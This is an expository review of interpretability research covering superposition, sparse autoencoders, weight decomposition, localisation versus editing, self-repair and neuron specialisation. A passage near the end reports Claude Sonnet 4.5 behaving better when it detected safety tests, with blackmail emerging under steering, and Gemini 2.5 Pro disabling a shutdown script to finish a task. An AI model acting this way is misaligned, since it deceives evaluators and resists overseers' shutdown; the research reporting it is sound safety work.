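The smallest useful example has three concepts in two dimensions, with their vectors 120 degrees apart at A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has a dot product of −0.5. We store a set of concepts by adding their vectors. We read a concept back by taking the dot product of the sum with that concept's vector and setting any negative result to zero.

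| Concepts present | Stored vector | Raw readings for A, B, C | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept is recovered perfectly when it is the only one active. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. If the two stored numbers were the activations of two neurons, the first neuron would respond to all three concepts. The second would have a positive activation for B, a negative activation for C and no response to A.

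Whether this arrangement reduces error depends on how often the concepts coincide. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.004. A model that gave A and B a dimension each and always guessed the average for C would have an error of 0.0475, about 12 times as much. If each concept is present 50% of the time, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25 for leaving out C. The two errors are equal when each concept is present exactly a third of the time.

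The result depends on setting negative readings to zero. Without that step, A alone would produce false readings of −0.5 for B and C. At 5%, the error would rise to 0.079, which is higher than the error from leaving out C.

Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements can arise from training alone. Their networks compressed a list of feature values x into a shorter vector Wx and were trained to recover the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. In one experiment, the networks had 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. Without the ReLU, they always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With it, they did the same when features were always present, but as features became rarer, they began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the least important. The first overlapping features formed pairs at opposite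 ends of a single direction, which is how a neuron with two unrelated poles would look. In another experiment, small networks computed absolute values while their features overlapped.

These experiments show that superposition can arise under conditions the researchers chose. There were more features than dimensions, most features were zero most of the time, and the training objective set how much each one mattered. In the basic version, the features were also independent random numbers, so there were no related features to group together. That version therefore cannot show whether a network trained on language would group related concepts or combine unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

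### Evidence from real networks

Evidence from both language and image models made superposition persuasive. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is the model whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14. That score and OpenAI's figure of 1.7% both measure how well people could describe neurons with the tools of the time, so neither shows that superposition made the neurons hard to describe.

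Bricken and colleagues also found a different cause. They tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, in some cases only one. The neurons still mixed concepts. A small calculation in the paper explains why. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token:

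- If the neuron detects only the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron detects either of the first two, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The standard training objective for language models therefore rewards the mixed neuron. In this example, mixing any two of the four situations would work equally well, so the mixture would look as arbitrary as one produced by superposition. Arbitrary mixtures could exist even if superposition is rare among neurons.

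The best-known image example comes from InceptionV1, where one neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Cammarata, Chris Olah and others, 2020) described a second example, a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, as if the network were storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons for later layers to recover.

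### Cammarata's rereading of InceptionV1

Cammarata now considers both examples mistakes. According to 高, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Its positive pole responds to pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat, and its negative pole responds to round faces, balls and wheels.

高 attributes the original misreading partly to feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 was trained on many images of cats and dogs, so the technique tended to add whiskers and fur, and researchers concluded that the neurons detected animals. Cammarata's team constrained the technique to stay close to the way real images activate the neuron, and also examined the negative pole.

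The supposed dog neurons in the second example turned out to detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Information about cars passes through them to separate car and dog circuits later in the network. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers the car from that particular combination, although the superposition account requires one to, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

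The new account of the cat-and-car neuron is better than the old one because it makes a riskier prediction. If the neuron mixed cats and cars arbitrarily, we would have no reason to expect it to respond to a jet of flame. The failure to find a second circuit is weaker evidence, since few researchers may have looked for one after the field turned to SAEs.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 after changing its architecture but not its size or training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars.

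高 describes a more extreme test, in which the team cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The network had no residual stream to carry information around this layer. The 10 neurons remained readable, and one of them replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. 高 also reports that features from an SAE responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

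These are the right kind of experiments, because superposition and Cammarata's theory predict different results when neurons become scarce. They have two limits. First, someone could find every neuron readable and still miss information in combinations of neurons, so a full test would also look for concepts that only combinations reveal. Second, InceptionV1 sorts images into a thousand classes, which probably requires far fewer concepts than predicting text. The closest language equivalent of the shrunken layer is the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, whose 512 neurons had to handle all kinds of text. One of those neurons responded to both HTTP requests and Korean text, which counts against extending Cammarata's result to language, unless newer tools find a connection that the older ones missed, as they did for cats and cars.

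### What learned features offer, and what they cost

An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Bricken and colleagues write the neuron activations x at one token as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one feature. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. In the three-concept example, an SAE should learn the directions of A, B and C and rewrite (−0.5, 0.87) as B at strength 1. For the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied a set of 4,096 features most closely.

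Features should allow more selective control than neurons. Suppressing the mixed neuron to reduce Korean text would also affect citations and HTTP requests, while suppressing a feature for Korean should not. A transcoder uses features to describe what a layer computes, as well as what it represents. It learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input through a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so researchers can trace how features in one layer produce features in the next.

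The most obvious drawback of SAEs is reconstruction error. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that papers hid this by reporting loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much more serious. The error prevents a complete account of the model, but an engineer who only wants to steer can largely avoid the problem by changing one feature's contribution and leaving the unexplained remainder in place.

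Feature splitting makes it unclear which features are real. As researchers enlarge the dictionary, a broad feature tends to split into narrower ones. A feature for Korean text might become separate features for Korean news and Korean dialogue, and an engineer who suppressed only the news feature would leave the dialogue feature intact. In the extreme, a dictionary could memorise its training data by giving every example its own feature.

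A related problem, absorption, can leave gaps in a feature that otherwise looks general. Suppose a dictionary has perpendicular features for "Korean text" and "Seoul", and the word for Seoul in Korean script should activate both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the SAE instead learns a single "Seoul" direction that already includes the Korean part, it needs a strength of only about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours this solution. The "Korean text" feature then doesn't activate on that word. Its description looks correct on almost every Korean passage, but suppressing it fails wherever a more specific feature has absorbed it.

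Using either features or neurons also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning when its strength changes or when a model adds it to another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but steer for an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results do not show that the directions a model normally uses do the same. Still, an engineer who has tested a feature at one strength should not assume that doubling it produces more of the same effect.

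### Components of the weights

SAEs and transcoders describe activations with a second model, so an engineer who finds a useful feature still has to work out which original weights to edit. Parameter decomposition divides the original weights into components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

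VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 components. Each component has a read vector V and a write vector U, and for an input x it contributes (V · x) × U. Neurons already divide the output matrix of an MLP block in this way, since each neuron contributes its activation times its output vector. VPD drops the requirement that a component read only one neuron. It also applies to attention, which has no neurons, and many of the components it finds there are spread over several heads.

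Training looks for components with four properties:

- Together they add up to the original weights.
- Only a few of them are needed at any token.
- Removing the unneeded ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

The third property makes the method adversarial. Two components could push the output in opposite directions, so that removing either one alone does damage but removing both does not. A test that removed every apparently unneeded component at once would miss them. VPD therefore searches during training for the combination of removals that does the most damage. This requirement should also prevent splitting, because surplus copies of a component would interfere whenever the search left them switched on. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many components available, the number in use stayed between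 about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of features in use in transcoders grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

The main decomposition used 9,972 components, with an average of 205 needed at each token. Replacing the original model with all of them raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only those that VPD marked as needed raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, losses that the original model had reached after about 8% to 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging removals broke the decomposition completely, so some components that VPD marks as unneeded do matter in combination.

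Some early decompositions also contained components that, like some neurons, had two unrelated roles, depending on whether V · x was positive or negative. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequently used components to discourage this.

### Whether the neurons are overcrowded

These counts are part of the evidence for Linsefors's argument that superposition belongs in the residual stream and not among the neurons. Linsefors also co-wrote the VPD paper.

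The VPD model has 12,288 neurons but only 9,972 components in use, many of which belong to attention. In the second layer, 386 of the 848 components belong to attention, leaving 462 for the two MLP matrices, compared with 3,072 neurons. If the neurons were crowded with unrelated computations, VPD should have found more components than neurons. It could have missed some, however, because its training favours small numbers of components and a very rare computation hardly affects the average loss. The model is also tiny compared with the ones people want to control.

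One objection to using neurons is that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several neurons for related concepts, which suggests an answer. A hundred neurons taken three at a time allow 161,700 combinations, and each neuron can keep its own meaning in every combination it joins. Under superposition, the meaning would instead belong to the combination, and the individual neurons would reveal little about it.

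If Linsefors is right, neurons are easier to read but their connections are not. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfect features would have to communicate through the crowded residual stream. Two features can then appear strongly connected because their directions overlap, even though the connection is useless or even harmful. Turner and colleagues call these connections interference weights. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Neurons communicate through the same residual stream, so an engineer who uses only the weights to trace a behaviour between neurons may follow connections that the model never uses.

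### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to change how their model completes emoticons such as ":)" and "XD". They wanted the model to write "o" after the first character, which turns ":" into the surprised face ":o". Colons, semicolons and the letter X have many other uses, so the edit could not make the model write "o" after every one of them.

Several components in the third layer's MLP were active almost only on the first character of emoticons. The researchers chose one of them, left its read vector alone and replaced its write vector with a multiple of the direction that raises the score of "o". They had to reverse the new vector because the component's reading is negative on emoticons, so the edit would otherwise have made "o" less likely. The edited model assigned "o" a high probability after the first character of an emoticon.

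For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small additions to a weight matrix that engineers often use for fine-tuning. Each adapter changed the same matrix and learned from examples to predict "o", with a penalty for changing the predictions on the 20 tokens either side. They measured side effects as the change in the model's predictions on those neighbouring tokens, and across the whole dataset wherever the component was not needed.

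| Method | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on 10 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Not smaller than the manual edit's |
| Adapter trained on 947 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Smaller than the manual edit's |

The manual edit worked, but it was less precise than ordinary fine-tuning with about a thousand examples. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked an easy case, since the model had components devoted to emoticons. They also used the first editing method they tried. The last layer, which comes after the edited one, may have added to the side effects.

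The comparison favours the adapters in some ways. Their training penalised changes near emoticons, one of the two measures, while nobody tuned the manual edit to reduce either. The adapters also depended on the decomposition for their training data, because the researchers found the examples by looking for places where the emoticon component was needed. It would be easy to collect 947 examples of emoticons by other means, but it might not be for a rare or hidden behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues think component edits are more promising in such cases, and suggest training adapters that can change only the vectors of chosen components.

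The experiment does not include an edit to the output vector of the neuron most specific to emoticons, so it cannot show that a component is a better place to intervene than a neuron.

### What would favour each unit

Training language models with narrower MLP layers would directly test the neuron view. If their neurons covered broader but related concepts, as they did in the retrained image models, that would favour neurons. So would finding that the things each mixed neuron responds to in the 2023 one-layer model are related, which would need no new training. More practical evidence would be that editing single neurons has side effects as small as those of editing features or components.

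The strongest evidence for learned features would come from cases where a neuron's separate meanings need to be handled separately. For example, a feature might be used to remove Korean text while leaving citations intact, when no neuron or small group of neurons can do the same. The feature should also reappear in dictionaries of different sizes, because otherwise the dictionary, rather than the model, may determine what the feature covers. For steering, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons do about as well as trained methods, which makes it harder to justify training a dictionary.

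Weight components would be the better unit if the number in use did not grow in models thousands of times larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and if keeping only the needed components preserved more of the model's performance. They would also have to work better for editing. A component edit would be convincing if it had smaller side effects than both the best single-neuron edit and an adapter trained on examples that didn't come from the decomposition.

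## The case that finding a behaviour's location does not give control over it

Critics can accept that a neuron has a clear meaning and contributes to a behaviour, and still deny that it is a good place to intervene. They reject the inference that if a neuron is active during a behaviour, and the behaviour weakens without it, then changing that neuron should be the best way to change the behaviour. Supporters of neurons, learned features and weight components disagree about which unit to look for, but most hope that finding it will give them this kind of control.

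Suppose a model completing "The capital of Texas is" gives "Austin" a score of 12 and "Houston" a score of 9, and one easily described neuron supplies 2 of the 12 points. An engineer who wants the answer "Houston" ablates the neuron, which lowers the score for "Austin" to 10. In a choice between the two, the model still gives "Austin" a probability of 73%. A different edit to the original model, in a layer that had no part in recalling the capital, adds 6 points to "Houston" and raises its probability to 95%. The engineer correctly located a neuron that contributes to the answer, but editing elsewhere worked better.

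Researchers often check whether they have located a behaviour by changing the component they identified and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this test does not show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether changing the behaviour requires editing that component, or whether another component would have been a better choice.

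### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts that it completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, which lowers the probability of the right answer, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of that probability returns. On a prompt about which city the Space Needle is in, the probability of "Seattle" was 92.3% originally and 0.1% with noise. If restoring some layers brought it back to 50%, the tracing effect of those layers would be (50 − 0.1) / (92.3 − 0.1), or about 0.54.

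The researchers then edited the same facts at nine layers, one layer at a time, using ROME, which inserts a new fact by changing an MLP block's output matrix. They measured how far each edit moved the probability of a chosen false answer towards 100%. If the location of a fact determined where to edit it, edits should have worked better at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact.

Edits were not more successful where causal tracing had found a larger effect. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so larger effects went with slightly less successful edits. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related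 method usually make their edits, yet edits in those layers generally work.

The first set of figures makes the case look stronger than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of that one layer. Other experiments in the study were a better test of whether tracing predicts editing success. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One version copied the design of causal tracing by forcing the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing was most informative in that version, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still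 worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others supply. If so, tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the model, which may not be where a change would most affect the answer. They conclude that understanding a model better does not necessarily show how to change its behaviour.

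Tracing did give useful guidance about which token position to edit, though not about which layer. It had helped to show that MLP blocks matter most at the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets others.

### Two neurons for grammatical number

Hase and colleagues worked with whole layers, so their findings may not apply to single neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied single neurons in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, which tested the claim that a model stores each fact in a handful of "knowledge neurons". They extended the test to grammar because a grammatical sentence has an obvious wrong counterpart. Replacing "those" with "that" makes "Carl cures those horses" wrong, whereas a false capital for Canada could be any of thousands of cities.

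Niu and colleagues used an attribution method to find the neurons in BERT that contributed most to predicting the right word. One neuron appeared for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Another appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither appeared for words of the opposite grammatical number.

Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words generally, including words such as "both" and "several" that the search had not used, and raised the probability of most singular ones. This is an excellent localisation by the usual standards, but the model seldom changed its answer. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the main test and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three related ones. If the right word is initially 100 times as likely as the wrong one, suppressing a neuron can remove nine-tenths of that advantage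 and the model will still choose correctly.

Suppression also made "scattered" less likely. This word usually comes before plural nouns, but "scattered rioting" is grammatical, so a neuron that applied the grammatical rule should not affect it. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. They found similar limits in ROME's edits to facts. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In their view, MLP blocks store "token expression patterns", or regularities in word choice, rather than knowledge.

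The evidence is stronger for the claim about control than for the claim about knowledge. A model could store the association from Canada to Ottawa separately from the reverse association. If so, the edit changed only part of what the model knows. The effect on "scattered" might also mean that the neuron tracks plurality of meaning, since scattered things are usually numerous. Either way, changing the plural neuron is a poor way to control grammatical number.

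### Self-repair

A neuron's effect can also look small because the rest of the network compensates for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred token with the fall in that score after ablating the layer. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation may also deprive later layers of information they need, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

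When researchers ablated one attention layer, later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped promoting it. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the token's score. These backups appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had thought was the cause.

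Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varies widely from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution. In the latter case, the prediction improves when the head is removed.

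Some of this repair happens without any component taking over the missing work. Ablation usually makes the residual stream smaller, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% difference in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

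When an attention head is ablated, single neurons can partly compensate for the loss. Some "erasure" neurons partly cancel the output of an earlier head. If a head adds 1 point to a score and an erasure neuron takes away 0.7, ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In the last layer of Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. An engineer could not simply ablate the compensating neurons as well, because they differ between prompts. In the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

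Self-repair, like redundancy, is a reason not to take a small ablation effect as a sign that a component does nothing. McGrath and colleagues add that self-repair is more likely to protect the more important components. Rushing and Nanda explain why searches for the components behind a behaviour can still succeed. A search only needs to separate important components from unimportant ones, and the differences are usually so large that even substantial repair does not change which components stand out. Both studies ablated attention layers or heads, so neither measures how much repair follows the loss of a single MLP neuron.

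### Corrections in an undamaged model

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers counteract one another even without ablation or other interference. In five of the seven model families they examined, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between consecutive layers' updates was about −0.2, so if the updates are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

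When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Among the directions in which a layer wrote most strongly, the next layer tended to reverse some almost completely and strengthen others by about half. Even an engineer with a perfect description of a neuron could therefore amplify it and lose nearly all of the added effect one layer later, if the neuron writes along one of the reversed directions.

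Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer promotes several possibilities and the next layer uses context to suppress the wrong ones. At the final "202" of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might promote "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might suppress the first two. A neuron that promoted "thousand" would then be easy to interpret and often active, but have little lasting effect. They did not test this explanation directly. They also suggest, without testing it, that this correction is why earlier researchers had to raise SAE features to as much as ten times their normal maximum before steering worked.

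### DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had largely stopped pursuing a complete account of how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists self-repair, superposition and the persistent errors of SAEs among the obstacles. It proposes judging research by "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems in current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, whether or not they explain anything.

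The main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, partly because it detected that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had not worked out which neurons detect a test, and SAE features did no better than this simple vector. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concludes more generally from his team's work that SAEs are good at suggesting new explanations, but simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

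In another case, the team explained a behaviour without locating it inside the model, whereas in the Sonnet case they had gained control with little explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

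The Sonnet work also shows that a change in behaviour can be misleading without some understanding. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but did not bring out the blackmail that a more effective vector did. Someone who judged the vectors only by whether the model mentioned the test would have thought they had all worked.

Some researchers worry that this approach will discourage the search for understanding. In the discussion below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical value of their theories, and another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues more specifically that studying a model's internals takes more resources than prompting it, so if both are judged by the same practical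 measure, only work that beats the baseline will survive, regardless of how much it explains.

Google DeepMind partly answers this by including tasks that measure understanding, such as giving a model a secret goal and asking researchers to find it. The team also says that full reverse-engineering is one bet among several and that others may reasonably continue to pursue it. Its argument is therefore about where an additional researcher would be most useful, and it does not imply that neuron descriptions are wrong.

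### How far the argument reaches

The most obvious reply is that older localisation methods were coarse. Hase and colleagues restored five adjacent layers at a time, and their edits changed a whole layer's output matrix. Tracing could show the same effect for a layer where three neurons carry a fact as for one where thousands each carry a little of it, although the first might be much easier to edit precisely. Hase and colleagues also used small models, and they caution that larger ones may behave differently.

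Niu and colleagues share Hase and colleagues' doubts about localisation but reject their wider conclusion. They argue that a fuller account, covering attention and all the steps that lead to an answer, would improve control. On this view, the plural neuron gave poor control because it was one part of a longer process, and researchers should describe the rest of that process instead of giving up on explanation.

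A neuron can be a poor place to edit and still be essential to an explanation. In the Texas example, an explanation that left out the neuron would not account for 2 of the 12 points. Shone and Dunlap found something similar in real models. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but they could still work out how it recalled the fact.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer about as well as trained methods, which is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' view, that neurons are no use for control. But it does not show that finding a behaviour's location gives control over it. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by what their output vectors promote, so they already had evidence about what changing each neuron's activation would do. A neuron's activity during a behaviour, or the damage from ablating it, provides much less of that evidence.

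On this argument, a neuron can be active during a behaviour, or necessary for it, without being the best place to intervene. A successful edit also does not prove that the model originally stored the behaviour there, and an ablation with little effect does not prove that the neuron is irrelevant. Well-chosen neurons might still offer more precise control, even if it is no stronger. To find out, researchers would have to compare edits to the located neurons with equally large edits to other neurons, and measure the side effects of both.

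## How finely neurons specialise by subject, language and relation

An edit to a neuron can be only as narrow as the neuron's role. There is good evidence that models use different neurons for different broad abilities and subjects. The evidence for narrower divisions is much weaker, partly because most studies compare subjects that have little in common.

### Broad cognitive domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether models divide their work as the human brain does. They gave six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters up to 46 tasks in four domains, each supported by a different brain network in people: language (mostly grammar), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

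Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". In one social task, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model must say how Ali feels. Han and colleagues used an attribution method to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the change in the answer, and kept the top 0.1% for each task, or between about 1,300 and 2,500 neurons depending on the model. A neuron that responds only to the format of the prompt has about the same activation on both versions, so its estimated contribution is small. Comparisons between whole subjects don't filter out such neurons in this way.

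The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. These figures are Jaccard indices, meaning the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 1,000 neurons share 230, the index is 230 / 1,770, or 13%. So tasks in the same domain shared nearly a quarter of their most important neurons, and tasks in different domains shared about 6%.

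Han and colleagues then took the neurons found with one task and replaced their activations during another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Suppose the neurons come from the "keys" task and the second task is to complete "Some customers know these", which needs a plural such as "men". The neurons receive the activations they would have had if the sentence had contained "this" instead of "these". If the model then rates "man" as more likely than "men", those neurons carry grammatical number in both tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

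| Source of the neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning accounts for about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs, which raises the average same-domain loss. If the four domains had equal weight, the average would be about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

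The loss also depends on how the neurons' activations are replaced, because activations from the other version of a prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to zero or to their average in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy within the domain fell by only 1.5 to 8.5 points, which was still at least 2.5 times the loss on other domains. Including lower-ranked neurons also made the separation much weaker. Replacing the top 5% in the same model, instead of the top 0.1%, lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains.

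Shared formats could explain part of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and a neuron that helps turn a conclusion into an answer in that template might score highly on all seven. Three social tasks use a similar template, which may partly explain why physical reasoning overlapped with the other domains more than any other domain did. Two checks suggest that format and vocabulary are not the whole explanation. GPT-2, which fails the reasoning tasks, did not show the same separation between reasoning domains on the same prompts. Grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were in meaning recovered the four domains only about half as well as grouping them by shared neurons.

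The division into four domains is therefore credible, but the domains are very broad. Arithmetic, logic and programming all count as one.

### Subjects

Claims that neurons specialise in a subject often rest on evidence that switching them off lowers the model's performance on that subject. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), switching off the 1% of neurons with the highest average activation lowered medical performance by 20%, and switching off 5% lowered it by 62.6%. These neurons matter for medicine, but they may be very active on all text, so the result does not show that they are specific to medicine.

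Zhou and colleagues compared subjects directly in six mixture-of-experts models. They used nine groups of texts covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, with 64 documents per group to find the important neurons and another 64 to check them. A neuron's importance for a group is

importance = √(sum over tokens of (routing weight × activation)²) × length of w

where w is the neuron's output vector. If the routing weight is 0.5 and the activation 4 on one token, and 0.25 and 8 on another, both products are 2. The square root of 4 + 4 is about 2.83, and if w has length 0.5, the importance is about 1.41. Squaring gives most of the weight to strong activations. It also removes their sign, so a neuron with one pole for medicine and the other for law could rank highly for both.

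The researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each group. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different groups. Randomly selected sets would share about 6%. This measure divides the number of shared neurons by the size of one set, unlike the Jaccard index, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 12.9% and 3.0% above.

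The same-group figures also show how much of the selection is noise. Repeating the selection with 64 new documents on the same subject replaced between 26% and 42% of the neurons. A real difference between two branches of medicine could easily be smaller than that.

Some of the same-group overlap comes from routing. If the router sends medical text to a few experts, two medical samples will share neurons because they use the same experts. Zhou and colleagues estimated this effect by keeping the number of selected neurons in each expert fixed and choosing the neurons at random. For example, if an expert has 768 neurons and 200 are selected for each sample, about 200 × 200 / 768, or 52, should match by chance. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, random selection predicted an overlap of 37.7%, but the actual figure was 66.1%. Samples from the same group therefore shared important neurons within experts more often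 than chance would predict, as well as sharing the experts themselves.

Another check divided each neuron's score by the square root of the number of tokens its expert received. In the same model, this reduced the gap between same-group and different-group overlap from 50 points to 28. Much of the apparent specialisation therefore reflected how often the router used an expert. This fits inneratom-ai's finding that sorting the tokens makes expert neurons look more selective. The rest reflects how strongly the neurons respond to each token.

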